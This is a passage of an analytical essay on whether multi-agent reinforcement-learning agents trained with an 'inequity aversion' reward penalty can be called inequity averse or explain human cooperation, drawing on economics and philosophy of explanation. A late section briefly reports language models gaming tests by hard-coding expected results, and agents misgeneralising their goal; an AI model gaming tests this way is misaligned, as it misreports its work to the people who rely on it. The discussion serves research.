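The comparison with people is loose. Hughes and colleagues cite experiments in which most subjects give between 10 and 50 percent of their money, and they present the agents' behaviour as consistent with that. But the agents' reward included a penalty that made giving advantageous. The game does allow an equal split, since the left agent can eat half the apples and then press the button.

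### The limits Hughes and colleagues report

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". A selfish agent in the same group can stay in the field and eat while the guilty ones clean. Hughes and colleagues state in one place that guilty agents must make up a large proportion of the group, and in another that the whole group must be guilty.

Success also depended on the task, with guilt suited to one game and envy to the other. A designer therefore has to know what kind of dilemma the agents face before choosing the penalty, and also has to choose the mix of agents. The agents respond to the rewards others have received rather than the rewards others are likely to receive, which causes problems in games where luck plays a large part.

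### A score to beat

Jaques and colleagues proposed a different addition to the reward, which agents earn when their actions change what other agents do next. The calculation compares the others' behaviour with what they would have done if the agent had acted differently, and a larger difference earns a larger reward. In one Cleanup run, an agent learned to move only when there were apples to collect, so the others could tell from its movements where apples were.

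Jaques and colleagues compare their influence reward with inequity aversion, the best earlier result. Each version of the influence reward scored higher than inequity aversion in one game and lower in the other. The basic version scored 1,073 in Harvest, against 750 for inequity aversion, and 190 in Cleanup, against 275. Another version, in which each agent learns to predict the others' actions, scored 588 in Harvest and 392 in Cleanup. They consider their result more impressive because their agents do not need to see one another's rewards. They treat inequity aversion purely as a training device, and the comparison would be the same if people were not inequity averse at all.

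Agents were also trained on a mixture of their own and everyone else's rewards. In Cleanup, every solution that scored more than 20 left at least one agent with nothing. This supports Hughes and colleagues' decision not to rely on the group's total reward.

### Rewards that evolved

To avoid setting the weights by hand, Wang and colleagues gave each agent a small neural network that turned all the players' recent rewards into an additional reward, and they adjusted the network through simulated evolution. When each agent had its own reward network and the agents met at random, the networks evolved to be selfish. The groups did no better than the baseline in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

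Cooperation emerged when all five players shared one reward network and evolution selected the networks by the group's total score. These groups did as well as the hand-designed inequity-averse agents. Evolution thus reintroduced the group's interest, while each agent still learned from its own reward.

The evolved rewards differed between the two games. In Harvest, the network's two final weights were large and had opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complex reward that keeps others from taking too much. In Cleanup, one of the weights was close to zero, and they conclude that it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which an economist would call altruism. So in Cleanup, where guilt had been most successful, a search that could have produced something like inequity aversion produced a simpler motive that worked equally well.

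Wang and colleagues offer their method both as a way to avoid hand-crafting rewards and as a possible account of how social tendencies evolved. The second aim makes the method a model of how such motives might arise in living things, rather than of the motives people have. The reward that evolved in Cleanup did not penalise inequality, so the result does not support the idea that evolution would produce inequity aversion in particular.

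### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, based their reward term on social value orientation, a concept from social psychology that describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between herself and others. They express it as an angle. At 0° an agent aims to have all the reward itself, at 45° it aims for its own reward to equal the average of the others', and at 90° it aims for the others to have all the reward. The agent loses points in proportion to the difference between its target angle and the actual one.

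They liken the 45° agents to inequity-averse ones. The table gives their results for groups of five drawn from populations of 30 agents, in Cleanup and in a variant of Harvest with separate apple patches. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Population | Harvest score | Harvest equality | Cleanup score | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
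| All 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 45° agents shared almost equally in Harvest but collected almost nothing in Cleanup, where the guilty agents of 2018 had done well. One likely reason is that agents are penalised for being behind as well as for being ahead. An agent that cleans while the others eat misses its target and loses points, much as an envious agent would, and envy had not helped in Cleanup either. The angle also doesn't depend on how much the agents collect, so five agents with one apple each meet the target as well as five with a hundred each. McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by testing altruistic agents, and another value might have suited the 45° agents better.

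The altruistic populations had high scores but low equality. Most agents worked for the others, and a few specialised in eating. Mixed populations avoided this in Cleanup and had the highest score. In the mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined more closely, agents with higher target angles cleaned more and were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch. On the whole, though, the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their target angles implied.

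Of the later studies, this one comes closest to offering such agents as a model of people. McKee and colleagues suggest using them as "a modeling tool for social psychology research" and to train agents that can adapt to human behaviour. They did not compare the agents' choices with those of people playing the same games, so the first use was still a proposal.

### The term as a standard component

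*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) classes additions to an agent's reward, such as these penalties, as reward shaping. It uses the term "intrinsic motivation" for shaping that depends only on other agents' rewards, because such shaping represents social motives beyond the agent's own gain. On this usage, a psychological label depends on what goes into the reward, regardless of how the agent then behaves.

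*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) presents inequity aversion as an earlier method for making agents fairer and more cooperative. Its formula for inequity aversion compares the players' rewards at the current step and has no running totals. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses inequity-averse agents as a baseline. It traces the term to a model in behavioural economics, but describes agents that lose utility when the others' rewards at the previous step differ from their own. Both papers use the name for a training method, and following either description literally would train the agents on a different signal from the one used in 2018.

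Demir and colleagues tested the penalty with ten agents in Harvest, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. The penalty made the low earners stop moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Standing still does nothing to close the gap, so one would not expect it from someone who hates being behind. Perhaps the penalty was so large that it outweighed the small reward for an apple. With social value orientation instead, the low earners kept moving but aimed their beams at the high earners, which reduced the gap. Demir and colleagues' corrected version of inequity aversion got both groups to cooperate. The researchers draw on human ideas of fairness, such as progressive taxation, to decide what agents should be penalised for, and use the result as a training device.

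Mohamed and colleagues also use "inequity aversion" to name a way of training agents, but it worked poorly when their agents saw only part of the map and had to estimate the others' rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents earned nothing without memory and collected about 400 apples with it. Agents trained with another of their methods collected about 1,280 without memory. In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents did no better than agents trained on their own apples. Mohamed and colleagues blame the forecast of future reward that they had added to the comparison between agents. An agent's forecast is unreliable for parts of the map it has not learned about from its own position, so it reacts to differences in reward that do not exist. The failure is therefore evidence against their version of the term, but little evidence about agents that can see one another's actual rewards.

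### A weight taken from people

None of these studies took the strength of the penalty from human data. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to do this for a different kind of guilt. They used an existing experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. They compared how a partner's bad result affected people's happiness after their own choice and after the partner's choice. They then used the difference, 1.118, as the weight on guilt in the reward of two artificial agents playing a similar game.

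The guilt penalty applies when an agent picks the lottery and its partner gets less than the lottery's average payout. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt penalty, it depends on who made the choice and does not compare the two players' earnings. People chose the safe option for themselves and their partner 48.4 percent of the time. Agents with the human-derived penalty weight did so 45.9 percent of the time. The rate was 39.8 percent with a weight of 1, 15 percent with a weight of 0.5 and 10.1 percent without the penalty.

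Mehta and Shah present this both as a better way to choose a training reward and as evidence that human data can set its size. The match is close, but the evidence for the weight is very weak. Its standard error is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with a weight many times larger. Each condition also had only one training run. The weight was originally a difference in happiness ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, but in the agents' reward it multiplies a loss in payoff. The experiment doesn't show that one point of happiness corresponds to one unit of payoff, so there would be no particular reason to treat 1.118 as the human value even if the estimate were precise.

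## Does the as-if defence of the name still work when the term comes first?

Mehta and Shah at least started from measurements of people, whereas Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind took only a formula and its name from economics. An economist sees a responder refuse $3 out of $10, infers that her α is at least 0.75, and only then calls her inequity averse. Hughes and colleagues worked in the opposite order, starting with a formula that already had the name, then setting its weights, training the agents, and observing their choices.

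The reversal is not quite complete. The researchers tried a range of weights and reported the ones that gave the strongest results, α = 5 and β = 0.05, so the agents' behaviour influenced the weights here too. But an economist has to accept whatever α a responder's refusals imply, while the researchers could discard any weight that failed to make the agents cooperate.

Calling such an agent inequity averse may only mean that it behaves in a way economists have observed in people, giving something up to make an outcome more equal. It may also mean that an aversion to inequality produces the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues also make a claim about human beings when they write that their results "help explain how large-scale cooperation may emerge and persist". Each of these claims can be true without the others. An agent might share its apples without being averse to anything, or it might have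 a real aversion that has nothing to do with why villagers maintain an irrigation system.

### Why the defence has little left to do

Friedman's as-if argument was meant for the claim about the pattern. It lets an economist use a formula without believing that anyone calculates it, as long as the formula's predictions come true. The argument works because the predictions can fail. For example, the Fehr–Schmidt formula implies that nobody offers more than half in an ultimatum game, and economists can't control what proposers offer.

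It is odd to say that the agents behave as if inequality reduced their reward, because it did reduce their reward. If their behaviour doesn't fit the pattern, the designer can raise the weight on the inequality term, train for longer or change how fast the smoothed rewards fade. An economist cannot raise a responder's α when she accepts an offer that the model predicted she would refuse.

The agents' behaviour may still not fit the name, because the designer sets the penalty but training determines how the agents respond to it. In Harvest, the guilt penalty hardly changed the outcome. When Demir and colleagues paid some agents less per apple than others, the low earners with the penalty stopped moving, which did nothing to close the gap. "These agents act as if they disliked inequality" is therefore an empirical claim, and it is sometimes false. Even when it is true, it is evidence of how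 well a penalty trains a neural network, not of whether the formula is right about people.

### What the dictator-like games confirm

Hughes and colleagues present their three button games as a comparison with human behaviour in dictator games. The guilty agents gave away apples, like the many people who give away money, but the baseline agents did not.

Suppose that Fehr and Schmidt are wrong about people, and that human dictators give only because they were brought up to share. The guilty agents would still have pressed the button, because the code penalised them for being ahead. If Fehr and Schmidt are right, the agents would have pressed it just the same. In probability theory, evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis according to

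new odds = old odds × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

Here the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The human experiments are evidence about people, but they were available before anyone trained an agent, and the agents add nothing to that evidence.

The supplement describes the giving as "irrational", in quotation marks, and it is irrational only if apples are all that counts. Pressing the button could still increase the agent's subjective reward. The button games show that training worked.

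They also test the adaptation of the formula. Because the totals fade over time, pressing the button closes the gap only gradually, and a learner might have failed to connect the two. The guilty agents did connect them, so the adapted formula keeps at least one prediction of the original, that some players will give when they could keep everything. The test is not demanding, however. Hughes and colleagues compare how often the agents pressed the button, whereas the human experiments measured the share of the money that people gave. Many different weights could have produced more pressing than the baseline without matching that share.

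### McDermott's renaming test

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until he can prove otherwise, and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

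*Truly Part Of You*, an essay on the same problem, repeats another of his examples. To represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind, a program linked a token labelled HAPPINESS to one labelled STATE-OF-MIND. Neither token had any content beyond its label. If the programmer renames the second token G1073, the program contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073, which he may find less impressive.

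Calling the added term a "relative-reward penalty" does the same for the agents. Most of the 2018 findings can still be stated in these terms. Groups of agents with a relative-reward penalty for being ahead collect far more apples in Cleanup than groups without it. One agent with a penalty for being behind is enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably. The benefit disappears if the penalty arrives late. These sentences are as informative as the originals, and anyone who wants to train cooperative agents can use them.

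Other statements depend more on the name. Hughes and colleagues write that guilty agents must make up a large proportion of the group to succeed in Cleanup, and that this "mirrors the cultural modulation of advantageous inequity aversion in humans". They mean that people's dislike of being ahead depends on their culture. With the neutral name, the statement would be that a penalty works only if a large proportion of the group has it, and that this mirrors how a human dislike is stronger in some societies than in others. Little connects these two facts except the shared name.

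The paper's abstract has a similar gap. It presents as its key insight that many people have inequity-averse preferences, then moves on to agents with inequity aversion and ends with the emergence of cooperation. If it described the agents as having a relative-reward penalty instead, readers would want to know how that penalty resembles whatever people have. The resemblance may exist, but it needs an argument.

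McDermott's criticism is too harsh here in one respect. His HAPPINESS token was empty, while the relative-reward penalty is a published equation that closely follows the one economists call inequity aversion. As a reference to that equation, the name is accurate and credits the economists. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises "suggestive definitions" in the field and mentions techniques named "curiosity" and "fear", but accepts that such a name can usefully point to a source of inspiration if researchers qualify it properly. Hughes and colleagues qualify theirs by speaking of "reductionist models" of envy and guilt.

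*Troubling Trends* also points out that once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later papers will confuse their readers whether they keep the word or replace it. This has happened with inequity aversion. Two of the later papers use the name for penalties that compare rewards at a single step, without the running totals, so a reader can no longer be sure which equation the name refers to, let alone which motive.

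*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* argues that shorthand, such as IBM's claim that its Watson program could "read" medical texts, misleads the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems. Many researchers would defend the name "inequity aversion" as shorthand too, and say that everyone in the field knows this. But the remark about cultural modulation suggests that the name can influence even experts who know exactly what the penalty is, because the people who made the remark had written the penalty themselves.

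Economists have faced the same complaint. Berg and Gigerenzer head one part of their critique "Neoclassical + New Parameters with Psychological Names = Behavioral Economics?", and α and β are clearly among the parameters they have in mind. One could rename them relative-payoff weights and ask what we still learn from the ultimatum game. But economists have also tested the name with experiments whose results the formula could not settle in advance, for instance by letting a machine make the offers or by scanning people's brains while somebody else gets paid. Some of this evidence supports the name, and some of it suggests that many responders are angry at the proposer.

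### What the designers gain

Putting the term first avoids Berg and Gigerenzer's charge of circularity, because nobody infers the agents' β from their behaviour. The designer sets it in the code before the agents collect any apples, and can set both weights to zero to see how the agents behave without them.

The comparison with the baseline is good evidence that the added term caused the change, but the two groups may also have differed in what they could observe. Agents with the penalty see everybody's smoothed rewards, and Hughes and colleagues do not state whether the baseline agents saw them too. The delay experiment avoids this problem if agents with delayed penalties could observe the same things as those with prompt ones, because then only the timing of the penalty can account for the difference between them.

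The further claim that the penalty worked because it depended on unequal rewards has some support. The penalty for earning more than others helped most in Cleanup, and the penalty for earning less helped most in Harvest. If any deduction from reward would have worked, it should not have mattered so much whether agents were penalised for earning more or for earning less.

A more direct test would be to calculate each agent's penalty from the smoothed rewards of players in another of the twenty-four copies of the game that run at once. The penalties would be about as large as before, but unrelated to the agent's own neighbours. If cooperation vanished, the comparison with neighbours would have been essential to it, but if cooperation survived, "inequity" would be the wrong word even for the penalty.

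There is therefore good evidence that the penalty caused the behaviour, and fairly good evidence that it did so because it penalised unequal reward. It is harder to show that an aversion caused the behaviour. If "aversion" just means the penalty, this claim repeats the one about the penalty in more human language. If it means something inside the acting agent, comparing groups with and without the penalty cannot reveal it, because removing the penalty changes everything that the agents learn. An agent in Cleanup might have learned to avoid being ahead, or to clean whenever the river looks dirty, and either would make it different from the baseline.

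### Growing cooperation and explaining it

Whether the agents help to explain human cooperation doesn't depend on what goes on inside them alone. Social scientists have argued for decades about what a simulated society can explain. The best-known case in favour comes from Joshua Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*. To explain how a social pattern comes about, he argues, a researcher has to put simulated individuals in an environment, give them simple rules, and show that the pattern emerges from their interactions. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In logical notation it reads

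(∀x)(¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

which means that for every pattern x, if nobody has generated x, nobody has explained how it emerged.

By this standard, the agents have an advantage over the 1999 model. Fehr and Schmidt prove that full contribution is an equilibrium for groups with the right weights, so no member gains by leaving it alone. Epstein allows that such a proof may explain why a pattern lasts, but it does not explain how the group reached it. The agents learn to cooperate through trial and error. If Epstein is right, explaining how cooperation emerges requires a demonstration of this kind.

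Epstein says explicitly that the converse of the motto doesn't hold. A set of rules that generates a pattern is a "candidate explanation", and it may be a poor one. His example is Barnsley's fern, a picture that a simple mathematical procedure draws point by point and that closely resembles a black spleenwort. But the procedure starts with the tip, adds a few outer branches, then a piece of the root, and goes back to the tip, which is not how any real fern grows.

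When several sets of rules generate the same pattern equally well, Epstein wants researchers to choose between them by experiment, "perhaps in the psychology lab". Researchers face this choice with Cleanup, where groups of agents have come to cooperate when given a guilt penalty, a reward for influencing others, an evolved reward that amounts to altruism, or a mixture of target angles for sharing. Each of these could explain why people clean up after one another, and success in the game does not favour any one of them over the others.

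In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein makes his standard stricter, requiring "cognitively plausible agents" that produce the pattern on a time scale that matters to humans. He also rejects Friedman's argument. He points out that a falling rock conforms to Newton's equations, but we would hardly say it acts as if it were solving them. And if people who reach the best outcome may be called "as if" rational, they might equally be called "as if" random or "as if" imitating, because random behaviour and imitation can reach it too.

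This makes it difficult to defend the agents on both grounds at once. The as-if defence of the name does not require the agents to resemble people internally, but explaining human cooperation in Epstein's sense does. The agents receive everyone's recent earnings as exact numbers and learn from twenty-four games at the same time, and their dislike of inequality may be many times stronger than any person's. These simplifications matter more than most because they affect the mechanism that is supposed to explain cooperation.

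### How possibly and how actually

Philosophers of science distinguish between explaining how something actually happened and explaining how it could have happened. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, writes the first as "p because q" and the second as "it is possible that: p because q", each under certain initial conditions. A how-actually explanation for human groups would be that they sustain cooperation because their members dislike inequality. The agents' behaviour supports something closer to the weaker claim that it is possible that groups sustain cooperation for this reason. The "may" in Hughes and colleagues' abstract fits this weaker claim.

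Šešelja adds that highly simplified models usually offer an even weaker kind of explanation at first, which she calls epistemically opaque. Such a model shows that one thing could lead to another but leaves unclear under what conditions it would. Researchers can reduce this opacity by testing whether the result still holds when they change the parameter values and simplifying assumptions. She cites the example of Zollman's simulations of scientific communities, where other researchers found that the results held in only a small part of the relevant parameter range and disappeared when some of the assumptions changed.

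The 2018 results are still opaque in this sense. Hughes and colleagues report the best weights from their sweep, but not how quickly cooperation fades as the weights move away from those values. They also do not publish the discount factor or the decay rate, which both heavily affect the strength of the penalty. Later researchers changed some of the assumptions, by rewarding agents unequally or hiding the others' rewards, and the original penalty or a close variant then did badly. Training agents with weights as close as possible to the average human ones would be a useful check. If those agents failed to cooperate, the model would demonstrate a possibility that is not open to people.

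Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, is more sceptical than Šešelja. His main example is a simulation of the Ancestral Puebloans, often called the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in northern Arizona from about 800 to 1300. The modellers reconstructed the climate and the soil, then added simulated households that moved, farmed and had children. The simulated population rose and fell much as the real one had, but unlike the real settlement, it did not die out completely around 1300. The modellers nevertheless took the close fit as a sign of explanatory power.

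Grüne-Yanoff thinks that the fit counts for little, because indefinitely many other rules would produce it. The modellers themselves got similar results when they simulated individuals of varying ages instead of households. He contrasts this with a car-crash simulation, which can explain why a windshield broke because it relies on well-confirmed laws of motion and measurements of the actual car. A social simulation would need comparable support for its rules of behaviour, from direct observation, established theory, or experiments whose results carry over to the people being simulated. He thinks that the possible histories generated by a simulation without such support are little more than "Just So Stories". He thinks having many such histories makes matters worse, since somebody still has to find the true one among thousands. Epstein calls the same abundance an embarrassment of riches and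 expects further experiments to sort it out.

Inequity aversion is better supported than the rules in the Anasazi model, because economists have studied it in living people in hundreds of experiments. But Grüne-Yanoff also warns that experiments hold the environment fixed, while simulated agents keep the same rule as their environment changes. This is a serious problem for the weight α, which Nunnari and Pozzi found to be much larger in games where the other player can act than when one person divides the money alone. If the weight changes that much between two simple laboratory tasks, we have little reason to expect any single value to hold for a thousand steps of picking apples, cleaning and fining.

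Grüne-Yanoff still leaves a more modest role for simulations. He describes a climate model that reproduced wind and pressure patterns for about four weeks and then broke down into chaos. The modellers stabilised it by assuming that the atmosphere loses no kinetic energy, although in reality friction turns some of it into heat. That false assumption cannot explain why the real atmosphere is stable, but it showed that the model had lacked something to dampen disturbances. He calls this a possible functional analysis because it identifies a job that something in the real system must do, without identifying what does it.

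This fits the DeepMind agents well. The delay experiment suggests that learners that struggle to connect an action with its distant effects need something that immediately discourages free-riding or overpicking. In the simulation, the penalty does this. Among people, guilt might do it, but so might gossip or an angry neighbour. If this is what the agents contribute, their designers have discovered a role, and "inequity aversion" names one candidate for it. Even this may credit the agents with too much by Grüne-Yanoff's own standard. He does not count the Anasazi model as a potential functional explanation because it failed to reproduce the abandonment of the valley, and Hughes and colleagues did not try to reproduce the record of any particular human group.

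### What people would have to do

*Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* objects to another of Epstein's views, that predictive ability should play only a minor part in judging an explanation, on the grounds that this goes against centuries of scientific practice. Whichever view is right, predictions would help here because so many rival rewards produce cooperation in the same game. If the agents cooperate for the same reason as people, people who play the game should succeed and fail under the same conditions as the agents.

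Several members of the 2018 team have since had people play Cleanup. They described this work in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) and later in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In the later paper, they acknowledge that laboratory experiments with people had not yet supported simulations of this kind. Human groups succeeded when players could identify one another and keep track of reputations, but failed when players were anonymous. The researchers then built agents motivated to seek a good reputation, and these showed the same difference.

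The guilt penalty does not predict this difference. It adds up the gaps between an agent and all the others, and swapping two of the others doesn't change the sum, so the agent loses the same amount whether or not it knows which neighbour is which. As long as the anonymous players could still see roughly how well the others were doing, a dislike of being ahead should have affected them as much as it affected the players with known identities. Their groups failed, so any such dislike was not enough to prevent failure.

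People also took turns at cleaning, as did the reputation-seeking agents. In the groups of guilty agents from 2018, two of the five consistently did large amounts of cleaning, which sounds more like a fixed division of labour. This doesn't show that the human players were indifferent to inequality, since a person may care about both fairness and her reputation. But in the one game where researchers have compared people with agents, the motive that matched the human pattern was reputation rather than inequity aversion.

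To support the inference from agents to people, an experiment would have to measure inequity aversion outside the game and then show that it affects behaviour inside the game. Researchers could estimate each person's β with a task like the modified dictator game that Blanco and colleagues used, then put people with high and low values in separate groups. If guilt makes people clean the river, the high-β groups should keep it clean even when everyone is anonymous. Adding one low-β person to one of these groups should produce a free-rider whom the others keep feeding, as happened with the guilty agents.

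The delay experiment also carries over directly to people. Some groups could see everybody's earnings throughout the game, and others only at the end. The agents needed a prompt penalty because they had trouble learning about distant consequences. People who understand the rules can foresee that they will end up ahead, and may feel uneasy about it long before they see the totals. If hiding the totals ruined cooperation among people with a high β and made little difference to the rest, that would be good evidence for the mechanism that Hughes and colleagues propose. If hiding them changed nothing, people might still be cooperating because they dislike inequality, but not because of the prompt penalty that made inequity aversion work in the agents.

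## Does a trained agent have an aversion, or only a policy shaped by penalties?

A person who dislikes being ahead brings that dislike into a game. The DeepMind agents, by contrast, need their utility function only during training, when its penalties for inequality change the network that later chooses their actions.

### How a penalty reaches an action

During training, the procedure that Hughes and colleagues used compares what happened over the last few steps with what the critic had forecast. The difference, known as the advantage, is

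A = u(t) + γ · u(t + 1) + … + γ^(k − 1) · u(t + k − 1) + γ^k · V(t + k) − V(t)

Here u is the subjective reward, V is the critic's forecast and k is the number of steps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1 and that an agent that is already ahead eats another apple. The apple is worth 1 and the guilt penalty is 0.4, so u is 0.6. The critic's forecast falls from 5 to 4, because a wider lead means more penalties to come. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0.6 + 0.99 × 4 − 5 = −0.44. This is negative, so the procedure adjusts the weights to make the agent less likely to eat when it is ahead.

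The penalty affects the agent's behaviour only through training. It changes the subjective reward, which changes the network's weights, and the weights later turn an observation into a probability for each action. Neither α nor β appears in that last step. If the researchers stopped training and deleted the line of code that subtracts the penalties, the agent would behave exactly as before. They would still have to calculate every agent's smoothed rewards, since the network takes these as input.

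In Fehr and Schmidt's model, lowering a proposer's β from 0.6 to zero immediately changes the predicted choice in the dictator game, but setting β to zero for a trained agent has no effect until further training changes its weights.

The critic comes closer than the policy to evaluating inequality. It learns to forecast subjective reward, so an accurate critic lowers its forecast when the agent takes a lead that will bring penalties. But these forecasts influence behaviour only through the advantage used to train the policy. After training, the policy chooses actions without them, so researchers could discard them. Because the same network produces both the forecasts and the policy, learning to forecast may still have affected the policy in other ways, such as by creating an internal signal for who is ahead that the policy also uses.

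The policy might respond to the gap in smoothed rewards, or it might only have a habit of cleaning dirty water. Either could have kept the penalties low, and training doesn't reward a policy more for keeping them low by responding to inequality.

### What sets off an act and what prepared it

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, which are easy to confuse here. His example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor.

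When an agent trained with a penalty for being ahead of others fires its cleaning beam, the triggering cause is its latest observation. The penalties from thousands of earlier steps are structuring causes, which explain why such an observation now leads to cleaning. "It cleaned because it was averse to being ahead" sounds like a claim about the moment of action, but the training record is evidence only for a claim about the agent's history.

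That does not rule out an aversion, since Dretske thought that people's reasons also work as structuring causes. A biological event sets off a movement, but what a brain state represents can explain why such an event produces that movement. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the conditions for this kind of explanation. The system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, and it must learn to behave in a certain way in that state, partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions if its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, and if pecking in that state brings it food. Dretske would then say that the bird's thought that there are red pellets in front of it governs its pecking.

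Whether the guilty agent has an aversion to being ahead depends on which internal state leads it to clean. If the agent learned to clean in that state because the state correlates with being ahead, it cleans because it represents itself as ahead. If the relevant correlation is with dirty water, it cleans because it represents the water as dirty. In both cases the penalty is a structuring cause, meaning that it explains why the state came to produce cleaning, so we can't infer what the agent responds to from the fact that the penalty shaped it.

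*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that many philosophers objected that Dretske explains why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, when they wanted to know how the state's content helps to cause each single movement. It argues that Dretske's own metaphysics can be extended to explain this. The objection matters for the name "inequity averse" because people use aversions to explain single acts, as when we say that a responder refused an offer because she disliked having less. If the name, applied to a trained agent, refers only to how the agent came to be the way it is, it explains less about the agent than about the responder.

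### Is reward the agent's goal?

Contrary to a common assumption, Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a network during training but does not guarantee that the network will pursue reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating a pizza than eat the pizza. A note he added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment. Hughes and colleagues used one of these methods.

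If Cleanup had a switch that turned off the guilt penalty, an agent with more than the others could flip it to raise its subjective reward without narrowing the gap. A reward optimizer would flip the switch and keep eating apples, but an agent averse to inequality would have no reason to flip it, because the others would still have less. So an agent that optimized its subjective reward would be averse to penalties, and would avoid inequality only to avoid them. If Turner is right about agents of this type, they are probably not reward optimizers, so they could have learned to avoid inequality itself.

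Instead of an aversion, trained agents may have learned something else that earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard demonstration. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin in a platform game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agents still played skilfully but often ran past it to the end. Similarly, agents in Cleanup may have learned to clean up dirty water, which could reduce their lead over others without being a response to that lead.

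Some researchers think Turner's conclusion applies to too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, cites the writer Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is most convincing for agents that plan. Butlin describes one such algorithm, R-Max, which keeps one table of the states each action is likely to lead to and another of the reward expected in each state. Before acting, it adds up the expected reward for every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action in the best sequence. If a designer trained R-Max on the subjective reward, its reward table would contain estimates of the penalties, and it would use them to choose every move. "Built to obey" would be a reasonable description of that agent, but the agents of 2018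 have no such table.

The argument has since moved to language models, which often score well in ways their developers did not intend, for instance by writing the expected test results into a program that is supposed to calculate them. Turner maintains that this is compatible with his claim, because finding an unintended solution to a task is different from seeking reward itself.

In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that in model-free training, a simple network receives an input and produces an output before the reward changes its weights, so the reward cannot affect how the network processed that input. He mentions an exception, algorithm distillation, in which a network receives past rewards as part of its input and can link them to its earlier actions. A reward can then change the network's next action even if its weights stay the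 same.

The DeepMind agents fall between these cases. Their input includes everyone's smoothed rewards, so a growing lead can affect what an agent does next. But the smoothed rewards are running totals of apples and fines, before any deduction for guilt or envy, and Hughes and colleagues do not mention an input that includes the deduction. An agent can therefore detect that it is ahead without detecting the resulting deduction.

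*Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent with a training cut-off first learns from feedback and afterwards only acts, while people do both throughout their lives. After the cut-off, a penalty can no longer teach the agent anything. In people, learning and acting are harder to separate. Someone who feels uneasy about having more money than others may give some away now and also become less likely to take such a lead again.

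### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

Whether or not the agents adopt the penalty as a goal, it need not express a preference of the people who wrote it. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows why. It separates the designer's goal from the reward the agent learns from, and looks for the reward that best serves that goal given the agent's limits.

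In one of their experiments, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. As soon as it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. But the bird can detect a worm only when it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
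|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | about 1 |
| Acting at random | 600 |
| Rewarded for worms and for actions it has not taken recently | 7,450 |
| Able to keep track of where it has looked | 11,530 |

In the best reward that Sorg and colleagues found, the weight on novelty was 0.989 and the weight on eating was only 0.147. The designer cared only about the bird eating worms, and the novelty bonus made up for the bird's lack of memory. Somebody who saw only the weights might wrongly conclude that the designer cared mainly about variety and only a little about worms.

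In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The bonus helped birds with an intermediate planning depth, but not birds that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the general definition. The optimal reward function for an agent A is

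r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the agent's whole history when it learns from the reward r, F is a measure of success, such as the amount of food eaten, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. F judges the result and r guides the learning, and the two can be very different.

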